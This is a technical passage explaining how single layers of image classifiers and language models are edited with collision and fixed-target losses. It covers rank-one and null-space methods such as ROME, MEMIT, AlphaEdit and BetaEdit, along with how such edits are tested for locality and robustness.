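Some perfect solutions to the moving-target loss are useless. If every weight is zero, the layer outputs a constant set by its bias. Every pair of pictures then collides, including x and x', and the later layers receive the same input for a van as for a goldfish.

ReLU adds more of these solutions because nonzero weights can also produce zeros. If the previous layer also ends in a ReLU, every entry in a key is zero or positive, so a unit whose weights are all negative outputs zero for every picture. Such a unit is called dead, and gradient descent can't change its weights because their gradient is zero too.

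For a linear layer, small steps from the original weights don't lead to this collapse. In the two-by-two example, gradient descent shrinks the second column of W and leaves the first unchanged. It stops at the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), which maps only one input direction to zero.

A step that is too large can ruin the layer without raising the loss. If a ReLU is added to the example, one gradient step with a learning rate of 3 lowers each entry in the second column from 1 to −2, so the layer computes (0, −2) for x and (−2, −4) for x'. The ReLU turns both into (0, 0). The loss and its gradient are now exactly zero, so training appears to have succeeded, but the output no longer contains any information about the van. Without the ReLU, the same step would have made the loss four times larger, and the engineer would have noticed.

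The fixed-target form rules out this collapse unless the recorded value is zero, because an all-zero output no longer matches the target. (Some training methods for language models instead recompute the target but block gradients through it.) The fixed-target form doesn't directly protect x, as the drift in the example showed. With either form, comparing the stored original activations of x with its activations after the edit catches both collapse and drift. This check takes little compute and needs no labels.

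### How many pairs one matrix can satisfy

Edits often use several pairs, and each whole-image pair supplies a key at every position. A linear layer can meet all of the fixed targets exactly if the keys k'ᵢ are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. If each key has N entries, at most N keys can be linearly independent. Bau and colleagues give the same limit for a matrix used as a memory, which can store up to N associations without error if the keys are at right angles to each other.

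After that, the values can no longer all be chosen freely. For example, the keys (1, 2) and (1, 0) add up to (2, 2), so the value for (2, 2) must be the sum of their values. If the pair for (2, 2) has a different value, least squares finds the weights with the smallest total squared error.

In the moving-target form, the new weights must map every difference k'ᵢ − kᵢ to zero. If those differences span the input space, the only linear layer that satisfies all the pairs has all its weights equal to zero.

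At VGG16's last convolution, each output depends on a 3 × 3 patch of 512 channels, or 4,608 numbers. Each whole-image pair supplies up to 196 differences, so the differences from 24 pairs could span all 4,608 dimensions and leave no direction free. The edit relies on snow producing differences along only a few directions.

In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on how much the least-squares approach can store in a real language model. They used it to write small made-up dictionaries into the feed-forward weights of Gemma 3 1B, then asked the model for the entries without showing it the dictionary. Accuracy was 100% for up to four entries, 98% for 16 and 91% for 32. With the dictionary in the prompt, the unedited model scored 100% at every size.

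The decline began long before the number of entries reached the layers' width of over 1,000, so overlap between keys may matter more than the number of entries. Mazzawi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much further when they tested with questions worded differently from those used to compute the weights, and they attribute this to overfitting.

TIME had a different weakness. When Orgad and colleagues used it to make 82 edits at once, 89% of images for the edited prompts were still correct, but only 47% of images for nearby prompts kept their original look. Testing only the edited inputs can therefore miss a loss of capacity that appears as unintended changes to other outputs.

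Exact conflicts are worse than crowding because no choice of W′ can resolve them. Suppose the early layers give the same key to snow under a van and snow under a skier, and the engineer wants the van's snow to produce the value for road while the skier's snow keeps its current value. The layer receives the same vector in both cases, so it has to produce the same value. Adding more pairs or training for longer can't help. The engineer has to edit a layer where the two keys differ, or unfreeze earlier layers so that training can make the keys different.

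Fixed targets can also conflict when all the pairs have the same purpose. Snow may look much the same in two photographs even though the roads it replaced look different. In the two-by-two example, suppose that k' = (1, 2) appears in two pairs, with targets (3, 1) and (5, 3). Least squares fits the average of the targets, (4, 2), which the layer already outputs for k'. The weights therefore stay the same, and the output matches neither target.

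The moving-target form has no such conflict, but it merges more inputs. If k' has to collide with both k₁ and k₂, then k₁ and k₂ must collide with each other, so the layer can no longer distinguish the two road surfaces. That may be harmless for classifying vehicles, but it would be a poor result for a network that needs to recognise wet roads.

Keys that are close but not identical lead to large weights when their targets are far apart. If two keys differ by a vector of length 0.01 and their targets differ by a vector of length 1, the new weights have to magnify the difference between the keys a hundredfold, and they will magnify the same direction in every other picture too. A penalty on the size of the change, such as TIME's λ or Mazzawi and colleagues' similar term, prevents this by allowing some error on the pairs.

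### Layers with a residual connection

When a residual connection, or skip path, adds a layer's input h back to its output g(h), the edit has to match the sums h + g(h). The edited function g′ must therefore satisfy

g′(h) − g′(h') = h' − h.

In a residual layer, g′ has to produce a difference that exactly cancels the one on the skip path, whereas an ordinary layer only has to stop responding to the snow.

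In the two-by-two example, let g(h) = Wh, with h = (1, 1) and h' = (1, 2). Before the edit, the sums are (4, 2) for x and (5, 4) for x'. The smallest moving-target change now gives a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, −1), which maps h to (2, −1) and h' to (2, −2), so both sums become (3, 0). With the skip path, the second column has to become (0, −1) instead of zero, which increases the size of the change from 1.41 to 2.24.

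In the fixed-target form, g′(h') must equal g(h) + h − h'. This value can be negative, but a function that ends in a ReLU can't output negative numbers. Standard residual networks apply the ReLU after the addition, so g can return negative values.

When a block contains several layers, the skip path carries the block's input, while the last layer's key comes from the layer before it. The snow might change what the skip path carries but not the key. The last layer would then receive the same vector for both pictures and couldn't cancel the difference on the skip path.

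Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, work through the fixed-target version for language models, with the effect of context as the thing to reproduce. Their solution has two steps:

1. Change the feed-forward network's input matrices so that its internal activations match those of the reference input.
2. Change its output weights so that the output shifts by h − h', which makes up for the difference on the skip path.

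Dherin and colleagues handle the second step by adding h − h' to the final bias. This reproduces the context's effect exactly for one token, but it would be a bad way to edit a pair, because a bias shifts the output by the same amount for every input. Many recent models have no such bias. For Llama and Falcon, Goldwaser and colleagues make a rank-one change to the output matrix instead.

Gemma normalises the output of the feed-forward network and then multiplies each entry by a trained scale. Changing those scales requires dividing by activations, some of which are close to zero, so the update is algebraically exact but sensitive to rounding error. In 32-bit precision, the edited Gemma 3 1B chose the same tokens as the original model given the context. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, it matched only 87.5% of tokens until Goldwaser and colleagues changed the update to rely less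 on the scales.

Exact matching is not always possible. A layer that normalises its output to a fixed length, with no trained scale afterwards, can't produce a correction of any other length. Goldwaser and colleagues prove this, and add that they know of no real architecture built that way.

### Running the optimisation

Brown and colleagues report that learning rates were the main difficulty in getting these edits to work on image networks. The rates that worked ranged from 10⁻⁵, for some labelled fine-tuning of late layers, to 100, for some low-rank edits, and depended on the network, dataset, method and layer. The researchers ran preliminary tests to find a reasonable range for each network and method, then searched within it.

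The linear case suggests one reason for such a wide range of learning rates. Plain gradient descent on the moving-target loss converges only if the learning rate is below n/‖k' − k‖², so the limit is a hundred times lower in a layer where the two keys are ten times further apart.

In a low-rank edit, the update is a product UVᵀ, so the gradient for U is proportional to V, and the gradient for V is proportional to U. If both start small, the gradients are small too, which may be why such high learning rates worked. If both start at zero, they stay there, so the engineer needs a random starting point.

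The product also makes the problem non-convex, even for a linear layer. The columns (u, v) and (−u, −v) give the same update, but the point halfway between them gives no update. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy after low-rank edits varied noticeably with the random initialization. They ran each of these edits about ten times and kept the best result.

Training could run for up to 10,000 passes over the training pairs, because a learning rate that is too small can make an edit look impossible. It stopped early if accuracy on held-out edited pictures dropped below half of its best value so far, and the weights from the best point were saved. This stopping rule would detect a collapsed layer, since a network that gives every picture the same scores can't classify them. Like the search for the best layer, the rule needs labelled pictures.

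Batch normalisation rescales each channel using a running mean and variance, which a network normally keeps updating during training. Brown and colleagues turned these updates off, reasoning that the statistics would otherwise drift from those of the original training data towards those of the small editing dataset. This drift could harm the network on its original task.

A second reason to do this is that k and k' change if batch normalisation in the earlier layers keeps updating, even though every weight before layer l is frozen. The keys that the engineer stored at the start then no longer match what the network computes.

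## Keeping the edit from changing other inputs

A collision loss has no term for inputs outside the pair, so the optimiser can change the network's response to dogs or teapots if that helps bring snow and road together. To prevent this, an engineer has to restrict the weight change itself. Most methods do this using statistics of the keys the layer normally receives.

### Storing a new value and disturbing the old ones least

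Bau and colleagues treat the edited layer as a memory that already holds many associations. Let the columns of a matrix K be ordinary keys, meaning the vectors that enter the layer when the network processes ordinary inputs, and let the columns of V be their values. The derivation assumes that the original weights W minimise the total error ‖V − WK‖². The edit should keep this error as low as possible while storing the new pair exactly:

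minimise ‖V − W′K‖² subject to W′k' = v,

where v is the value recorded from the reference input. The solution takes three steps:

1. Write W′ = W + Δ. Because W already minimises the error, Δ adds exactly ‖ΔK‖² to it. This is the sum of the squared changes in the layer's outputs over all ordinary keys.
2. Minimise ‖ΔK‖² subject to Δk' = v − Wk'. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one per output, the condition for a minimum is ΔKKᵀ = Λk'ᵀ.
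3. Write C for KKᵀ, the second moment of the ordinary keys, which is the sum of each key times its own transpose. Multiplying by its inverse gives Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k')ᵀ.

The new weights are therefore

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k')ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk') / (k'ᵀC⁻¹k').

This update is rank-one, like the smallest fixed-target change, and equals it when C is the identity matrix. Otherwise, C⁻¹ shrinks the part of k' along directions where ordinary keys are large, so the update acts mostly along directions that ordinary inputs rarely occupy. The target v affects only Λ. An engineer can compute C once, from unlabelled inputs, and reuse it for every edit to that layer.

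### Who pays for the edit

In the two-by-two example, W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the edit has to move the output for k' = (1, 2) from (4, 2) to (3, 1). Suppose the layer's ordinary inputs produce ten keys, nine equal to the reference key k = (1, 1) and one equal to m = (1, 0). Then C has rows (10, 9) and (9, 9), C⁻¹k' is (−1, 11/9), and both entries of Λ are −9/13.

| Weights | Output for k | Output for k' | Output for m |
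|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Smallest fixed-target change | (2.4, 0.4) | (3, 1) | (1.8, −0.2) |
| Fixed-target change weighted by C | (2.846, 0.846) | (3, 1) | (2.692, 0.692) |
| Fixed-target change with k held exactly | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The weighting reduces the change in k's output from 0.6 to 0.154 in each coordinate, but increases the change in m's from 0.2 to 0.692. The sum of squared changes over the ten keys falls from 6.56 to 1.38, so the edit does less damage overall, but most of the remaining damage is to the rare input, m. If k appeared 99 times instead of nine, its output would move by 0.019 and m's by 0.961. In a classifier, m might be an unusual animal that appears in a handful of pictures, and the damage would barely lower average accuracy.

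An engineer could add a second constraint that keeps k at exactly (3, 1). But m = 2k − k', so a linear layer must then map m to 2(3, 1) − (3, 1) = (3, 1). All three inputs collide, and later layers can no longer distinguish m from the other two. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of input directions, which leaves room for more constraints, but each exact constraint uses up one direction.

The same weighting also helps the moving-target form. In this example, any weights that make k and k' collide must have a second column of zeros, so k, k' and m all get the same output. The smallest change puts that shared output at (2, 0), far from the reference input's original value. The change weighted by C puts it at (2.9, 0.9), which is the average of the ten original outputs and close to k's original output of (3, 1).

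Subtracting the mean from the keys before computing C can hide changes to ordinary outputs. Brown and colleagues disclose that their code for this method did this, unlike the original method. In the example, every ordinary key has 1 as its first entry, so subtracting the mean turns that entry into zero. When measured with the resulting C, changes to the first column of W appear to have no effect on ordinary outputs. But subtracting 1 from both entries of that column, which would satisfy the pair, would shift every ordinary output by (−1, −1). Brown and colleagues suspect that the error made little difference in their experiments, because normalisation near the edited layers would limit the means.

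### Fixing the direction and searching for the rest

If a ReLU or a normalisation step follows the matrix multiplication, the formula for Λ no longer gives the right output. Bau and colleagues keep the direction d = C⁻¹k' anyway and find Λ by gradient descent:

minimise ‖ v − f(k'; W + Λdᵀ) ‖ over Λ,

where f is the whole layer, including its non-linear steps. For a 3 × 3 convolution from 512 channels to 256, which they treat as a matrix with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, the search covers 2,304 numbers instead of about 1.18 million.

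For an ordinary key q, the update changes the layer's weighted sums by (d·q)Λ. If d·q is zero, these sums don't change, whatever Λ the search finds. For the other keys, the update still causes the least disturbance of any update that gives k' the same weighted sums, but only when disturbance is measured before the non-linearity.

An edit that covers several positions has several keys and could use one direction for each, but Bau and colleagues usually keep fewer directions. In their interface, the user marks a few similar regions, such as the heads of different horses. The method rescales the keys from those regions, using a scaling that makes ordinary keys vary equally in every direction, and keeps only the directions in which the marked keys are largest. For a snow edit, the user would mark snow in several photographs.

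They also searched with projected gradient descent, which adjusts all the layer's weights freely and, every 10 steps, removes the part of the change outside the chosen directions.

### How much the constraint helped

Bau and colleagues compared these methods on the image generator StyleGANv2. One edit made faces smile, and two others replaced church domes with spires or trees. For each edit they generated 10,000 images and measured how often it worked. They also measured unwanted change outside the mouth or dome with LPIPS, a distance between images that is zero when nothing has changed.

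| Method | Smiling faces | Unwanted change | Domes to spires | Unwanted change | Domes to trees | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, projected gradient descent | 84.4% | 0.04 | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Constrained, direct search for Λ | 87.4% | 0.14 | 80.0% | 0.10 | 59.4% | 0.13 |
| One layer, no constraint | 90.9% | 0.30 | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| All weights | 85.8% | 0.40 | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

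The percentages for domes are the shares of dome pixels that changed to the right category. With projected gradient descent, the constraint reduced unwanted change seven- to fifteenfold compared with editing the same layer without it. The constraint also made the dome edit work better.

The constraint made the edit less effective at adding smiles. The unmodified generator produced smiles in 78.4% of images. The constrained edit raised this by 6 percentage points, and the unconstrained edit raised it by almost 13. Human judges still preferred the constrained edit, rating the unconstrained edit's images as more realistic in only 6.8% of comparisons.

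The two constrained methods search the same set of updates, but the direct search caused several times as much unwanted change. The amount of unwanted change therefore depends on the optimiser's path as well as on the constraint. The two unconstrained methods had no penalty on changing other images, so the experiment compares the constraint with no protection and doesn't test whether a well-tuned penalty would have done as well.

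A rank-one update can also work better across images than the method used to make its target example. In a sample of 1,000 images, the church generator produced 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off 30 of the layer's units removed the ones in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Bau and colleagues used one image cleaned this way as the target for a rank-one edit, and the edited generator produced no visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

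### Low rank without the statistics

Brown and colleagues asked how much of this success comes from using a low-rank update alone. In direct low-rank editing, they train both thin matrices, U and V, to minimise the collision loss. They don't compute C, and they don't constrain V to directions in which ordinary inputs have little or no component.

In a convolutional layer, the update is a 1 × 1 convolution, which multiplies the channels by the same low-rank matrix at every position. A rank-one update to VGG16's last convolution has 1,024 parameters. The update can be added to the centre of the existing 3 × 3 weights, so the edited network needs no extra layer.

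They conclude that much of the effectiveness of Bau and colleagues' method comes from the rank restriction alone, although direct low-rank edits held up worse on corrupted pictures of the edited concept. The restriction limits how many directions can change, but changes in those directions can still affect other inputs. In a linear layer, each gradient step moves v, the single column of V, along k' − k, the change in the key caused by adding snow. The edit will therefore also change the layer's output for any ordinary key with a component along that difference, likely including keys from pictures of ski slopes. It will also change the output for keys that overlap with v's random starting point.

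Direct low-rank editing is still attractive when C is inconvenient to compute. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, C is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and estimating it requires ordinary inputs that the engineer may not have.

### Applying only part of an edit

An engineer can also finish the edit and then mix the old and new weights:

W_α = (1 − α)W + αW′,

where α runs from 0, the original network, to 1, the fully edited one. In a linear layer, every output moves a fraction α of the way to its edited value. With α = 0.5, the weighted edit in the example moves k' to (3.5, 1.5) and m to (2.346, 0.346), so the intended change and the collateral change both shrink by half.

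Interpolation can't improve the ratio of intended to unintended shift inside a linear layer, but it can still improve accuracy because the later layers turn activations into a choice of class. A small shift may leave the top class of an ordinary picture unchanged, while half of the intended shift may be enough to correct the prediction for a snowy one.

Brown and colleagues found this kind of benefit when they used a collision loss to edit single layers of VGG16 for vehicles on snow, either with all of the layer's weights free or with a direct rank-one update. ImageNet accuracy generally fell as accuracy on snowy vehicles rose, but the curves were roughly concave, so an intermediate α kept more of both than a straight line between the endpoints would predict. Brown and colleagues suggest interpolation as an alternative to stopping the optimisation early.

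In their other interpolation runs, they instead used labels to fine-tune CLIP to read handwritten digits and house numbers and to estimate distances in driving scenes. Their main claims about the robustness of "1-layer interpolation" come from these labelled runs, so the evidence for collision edits is limited to one network and one dataset. They suspect that interpolation works because edits usually move the weights only a short distance.

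### Projection in language models

Researchers have developed these protections furthest for language models, where they want to correct thousands of facts. They usually edit the second matrix in a transformer's feed-forward block. Its output is linear in its input, so they can compute the edit with exact formulas.

To make a model answer "Apple" to "Chrome was developed by", an engineer takes the key at the last token of "Chrome" and searches for a value that makes "Apple" likely. This isn't a collision objective, because the target comes from a desired answer instead of a reference input. But once the value is set, editing the layer is a fixed-target problem, and the same protections for other inputs apply.

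ROME uses Bau and colleagues' formula for one fact at a time. MEMIT, a later method for many facts, replaces the exact constraint with a compromise:

minimise ‖W′k' − v‖² + λ‖ΔK‖².

With a single pair, the penalty adds λ to the denominator of Λ, as in TIME, which shortens the update without changing its direction. In a linear layer, it therefore has the same effect as interpolation. With many pairs, the two differ because the penalty can shorten some parts of the update more than others.

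Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the compromise in *AlphaEdit*. They estimated C from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and found its eigenvectors, which are at right angles to each other. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the ordinary keys' squared components along its eigenvector. The eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero span the null space, along which ordinary keys have no component. AlphaEdit allows only updates of the form ΔP, where the matrix P projects onto this space. Since PK = 0, the edited layer gives (W + ΔP)K = WK, so the protected outputs don't change.

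After 2,000 edits that wrote deliberately false facts from the CounterFact dataset into LLaMA3, the model rated the new answer above the old one for 98.9% of the edits made with AlphaEdit and 65.7% of those made with MEMIT. The score on related facts that should not have changed fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, so AlphaEdit's projection did not fully protect those facts.

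One reason is that the null space is only approximate. Fang and colleagues treat any eigenvalue of C up to 0.01 as zero. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that C usually has no eigenvalues of exactly zero, in which case the true null space contains no directions and would allow no edit. They measured how far the outputs for protected keys moved over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3. The movement grew steadily and was often larger with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT.

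The toy example has the same problem. The eigenvalues of C are about 18.5 and 0.49, so an exact projection would leave no change possible. With a cut-off of 0.5, the projection keeps one direction, and the edit moves k by 0.051 and m by 0.898. The sum of squared changes is 1.66, which is worse than the 1.38 from weighting by C.

### Removing what keys have in common

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings*, argue that a key contains features specific to its subject and features that most subjects share. Their method, SUIT, collects the keys of 10,000 subjects and finds the strongest directions that together account for a chosen share of the keys' total squared length, such as 40%. It subtracts the part of the edited key along those directions, then uses the rest in AlphaEdit's formula. It also restricts the change in the value to two directions,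 one mainly for making the new answer more likely and one for making the old answer less likely.

One test compared SUIT and AlphaEdit on 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B. An unrelated fact counted as preserved only if its old answer still ranked first among all possible next tokens. By this strict measure, SUIT preserved 74.2% of unrelated facts and AlphaEdit preserved 31.0%. Both methods made over 97% of the requested edits.

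Restricting only the key preserved 74.7%, while restricting only the value preserved 44.6%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the choice of key direction. This is encouraging for collision edits, because the reference input fixes their target value and only the key can be restricted.

Removing more shared directions preserved more unrelated facts, but fewer edits carried over to rephrased questions. The same tradeoff would apply to a snow edit, since whether the correction works on new pictures may depend on a direction that snow shares with other white surfaces.

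### When keys overlap

The formula with C also predicts which other inputs an edit will affect. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines a coefficient for the effect of editing key kᵢ on key kⱼ:

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ).

The edit changes the output for kⱼ by p times the change it makes to the output for kᵢ. In the toy example, p is 2/13 for k and −9/13 for m. The value of p is zero only if kᵢ and kⱼ are at right angles after whitening, a rescaling by C^(−1/2) that gives ordinary keys the same spread in every direction.

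Hu and colleagues computed p for every pair among 128 subjects. They found overlap in every layer of every language model they examined. They attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles. Most values were close to zero, and larger models generally had less overlap, but a few pairs were almost inseparable. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would change Bukovsky's too, so separating the two would require a layer where their keys overlap less.

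Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *NAMET*, call such unintended overlap between edits an "embedding collision". When they used MEMIT to edit LLaMA2-7B, accuracy fell from 98.5% with 200 facts to 86.8% with 1,000, while average overlap rose. More than 90% of the failed edits ranked in the top half on at least one of three overlap scores, but 87.5% of all edits would do so by chance if the scores were independent.

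### Thousands of edits in a row

Hu and colleagues conclude that overlap is the fundamental reason why models break down after many successive edits. Newer results suggest that keeping a record of earlier edits can delay the breakdown considerably. After each edit, an engineer can add the edited key's term, k'k'ᵀ, to C, so that later updates avoid that direction too. AlphaEdit includes such a term. When Liu and colleagues edited LLaMA3 one fact at a time, 95.6% of edits worked after 2,000 edits with this record, compared with none without it.

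Liu and colleagues prove that the record also keeps the total weight change smaller, provided that the individual updates don't oppose each other. This would explain why the record preserves the model's general abilities as well as its earlier edits. Their method, BetaEdit, combines the record with a penalty for changing the protected outputs, and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits to cover past edits. After 5,000 CounterFact edits on LLaMA3, AlphaEdit had collapsed, while MEMIT with the record still scored 87.1% and BetaEdit 89.0%. After 10,000, only BetaEdit still worked, scoring 73.2%, but the share of unrelated facts it answered correctly had fallen from 21.8% before editing to 10.2%.

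Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits but found that the edited models often produced incoherent text. They couldn't determine whether the edits or the published code caused this. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested chose the new answer over the old about half the time, no better than chance. GPT-J's rate recovered to 97.8% at 10,000 edits, and they leave open whether an evaluation error explains the recovery. Liu and colleagues, using a stricter measure, found no such dip in GPT-J, which scored 95.9% at 5,000 edits.

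AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma-2, even with far fewer edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the model's normalisation after the feed-forward part rescales the update, so the linear formula no longer describes the update's effect.

Two other papers examine the weights and their updates. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated edits gradually distort the dominant singular directions of the original weight matrices, along which the matrices act most strongly. Its method, REVIVE, filters out the parts of each update that interfere with these directions. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that with a technique called lifelong normalisation, early edits can make later ones more reliable. Successive updates become nearly orthogonal and their sizes stay bounded.

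All these methods work best when the edits have distinct keys. Liu and colleagues tested edits with similar keys by attaching each new fact to the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of to its subject. Even with the record of past keys, only 54.7% of edits to LLaMA3 worked after 300 edits, and none worked after 2,000. A series of collision edits that all involve snow could have the same problem, since each would need to change the layer's response to similar keys.

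## Testing an edit on image classifiers

A loss of zero shows only that an edit fits its training pairs. Before relying on the edited network, an engineer needs four checks:

1. The trained pair. The network should treat the changed input as it used to treat the reference input, and its response to the reference input should not have moved.
2. New cases of the same concept, such as other vehicles on other snow.
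3. Ordinary inputs, whose treatment should stay the same.
4. Shifted inputs, such as blurred or noisy pictures, both of the edited concept and of everything else.

Yang, Huang and colleagues call the first three reliability, generalisation and locality. Their definition of locality requires every unrelated prediction to stay the same. This is stricter than keeping accuracy the same, because an edit that makes ten correct predictions wrong and corrects ten others leaves accuracy unchanged.

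Santurkar and colleagues (2021) concentrated on new cases and ordinary inputs. The fourth check comes from *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023), another version of the study in *Edit at your own risk*. Both studies used networks that are small by current standards, so the results are early evidence about the method and may not hold for newer models.

The trained pair is the quickest check and the least informative. Brown and colleagues found that edits overfitted their small training sets "quite regularly".

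### Real vehicles on real snow

For the snow edit, Santurkar and colleagues changed VGG16's last convolutional layer using one synthetic picture of a police van, then tested the network on real photographs. They chose seven ImageNet classes that often appear with roads, among them fire trucks, school buses, motor scooters and traffic lights. They searched Flickr for each class name followed by "on snow" and kept the pictures that clearly showed both the object and a snowy road. They found about 20 photographs per class, except for traffic lights, which had only nine.

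The edit lowered the error rate on several of these classes, even though none of them was the police van class and the snow in the training picture was a pasted texture. Fine-tuning on the same picture with the label "police van" did not help, whether it changed only the last convolution or the later layers as well. The test is too small to show how much any one class improved, because with 20 photographs a single picture changes the error rate by five percentage points.

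To check whether the edit did damage, Santurkar and colleagues used a segmentation model to find the 246 pictures containing snow among ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or from 227 correctly classified pictures to 224. Because the difference is only three pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the share of snow pictures that the edit causes the model to misclassify is wide, from roughly 0.3% to 3.5%.

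Accuracy on the full test set would have been a poor substitute for this check, because it would have dropped by only a quarter of a percentage point even if the edit had caused new errors on half of the 246 snow pictures.

Santurkar and colleagues used the entire test set, including these 246 pictures, to compute the key statistics that protect other inputs (the matrix C). The edit therefore partly protected the same pictures they checked for damage, which weakens the check. Computing C from one set of ordinary pictures and testing on another avoids this.

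For other edits, an engineer can find the classes most at risk by repainting the concept and seeing where accuracy falls. When Santurkar and colleagues repainted grass, VGG16's accuracy fell by 25% on croquet balls and not at all on collies, so an edit involving grass needs a test on croquet balls. The classes most at risk depend on the network. When they repainted trees, a ResNet-50 lost more than 30% of its accuracy on three-toed sloths, while VGG16 lost less than 5%.

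### The "iPod" label

The second real test used a ResNet-50 version of CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, which chose the class name whose text best matched the picture, without training on labelled examples of the classes. Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects, including a mug, a vase and a wine bottle, in three versions: bare, with a blank piece of paper attached, and with paper reading "iPod". CLIP classified the objects with blank paper correctly, so the word, not the paper, caused its errors on the "iPod" photographs.

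The edits made from the labelled teapot and from the can opener each corrected every error. The can-opener result is stronger evidence because its training pair included none of the six test objects and used a typed word, while the test labels were handwritten.

Fine-tuning one layer on the teapot photograph corrected only some of the errors. Fine-tuning the later layers too corrected most of them, but the network then classified other pictures as teapots, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures of iPods fell significantly. The edit did not substantially reduce that accuracy.

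### A larger test with repainted pictures

Santurkar and colleagues tested many more edits with their automatically repainted pictures. They edited a VGG16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a VGG16 and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. Each edit covered one concept and one style, such as wheels repainted as wood. The training pairs, usually three or ten, came from a single class. The test pictures came from that class and from others, and some had wood textures missing from the training pairs.

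They scored each edit only on the pictures that the network had classified correctly before the repainting, since a collision edit copies existing mistakes. The score is

% errors corrected = 100 × (N_before − N_after) / N_before,

where N_before and N_after are the numbers of repainted pictures that the network misclassified before and after the edit. If 40 errors become 28, the score is 30%. If they become 50, it is −25%. New errors cancel corrections, so a score of 30% could mean 12 corrections and no new errors, or 20 corrections and eight new errors.

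Santurkar and colleagues limited the loss of accuracy to 0.25% when choosing settings. On ImageNet, this allows 125 fewer correctly classified test pictures. Each class has only 50 test pictures, so an edit could misclassify every test picture in two classes and still pass. When no setting passed, they made no edit and the score was zero. They report that the exact limit made little difference to the results.

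With three training pairs, edits often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, and the improvement extended to new textures. Fine-tuning on labels also helped the class in the training pairs, but in other classes it typically caused more errors than it corrected. Using more pairs or allowing a larger loss of accuracy often increased errors in those classes further.

### Why edits carried over and labels did harm

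A simple linear layer shows how a correction can spread to a class that was not in the training pairs. Suppose snow adds the same vector s to the key of every vehicle. A police van's key changes from k to k + s, and a fire truck's changes from q to q + s. A moving-target edit that makes the van's two pictures collide must satisfy W′s = 0. For the fire truck, this gives

W′(q + s) = W′q + W′s = W′q,

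so its two pictures collide as well. If snow changes the fire truck's key by s + e instead, a difference of W′e remains. How well the edit generalises therefore depends on how similar the effect of snow is from one picture to the next.

Fine-tuning on a label, by contrast, usually minimises −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the labelled class y. Each training step raises the score of that class in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers the score of every other class j in proportion to p_j.

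Suppose the network gives a snowy police van probabilities of 0.5 for "snowplow", 0.3 for "fire truck" and 0.2 for "police van". One step on the last layer towards the label "police van" changes the three scores by −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8, times a constant. A snowy fire truck produces similar activations, so its scores change in the same directions, and the network becomes more likely to classify it as a police van. The label is consistent with both "ignore the snow" and "vehicles on snow are police vans". The teapot errors in the iPod test fit this explanation, and Santurkar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have corrected some labels there by adjusting the network's bias towards particular classes.

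Besides the missing label, the rank-one constraint may help explain why edits did better than fine-tuning, which could change weights freely. When Santurkar and colleagues removed the constraint, edits corrected significantly fewer errors in every class, a drop they attribute to overfitting. Fine-tuning on labels with a rank-one update would separate the effects of the label and the constraint.

### Later tests of similar edits

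*Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* repeats the snow and iPod tests on three CLIP vision transformers. One of its baselines, DirMatch, follows Santurkar and colleagues in training the network to match the representations of changed pictures to those of clean ones. DirMatch changes only part of the encoder's last block. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Snow, before | Snow, labels | Snow, DirMatch | iPod, before | iPod, labels | iPod, DirMatch |
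|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 55.8 | 72.0 | 48.9 | 80.0 | 97.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 53.4 | 55.8 | 73.9 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 91.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 38.9 | 98.8 | 87.8 |

Matching representations helped in all six cases. Training on labels was erratic, doing best on the largest network and almost nothing for snow on the other two. This supports the 2021 results but doesn't replicate them exactly. The training pictures came from each of the classes tested, so the experiment can't show whether a correction spreads to new classes. The sets were also small, with 140 pictures for snow and 90 for the iPod test, and the comparison doesn't include accuracy on ordinary pictures.

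After matching, ViT-B/16 recognised 97.7% of the household objects with text on them, which is suspiciously high given that it recognised only 75.0% of those without text. A pure collision edit makes the network treat pictures with text as it treats clean ones, mistakes included, so accuracy should have been near 75%. The excess suggests that the training also taught the network about the test objects.

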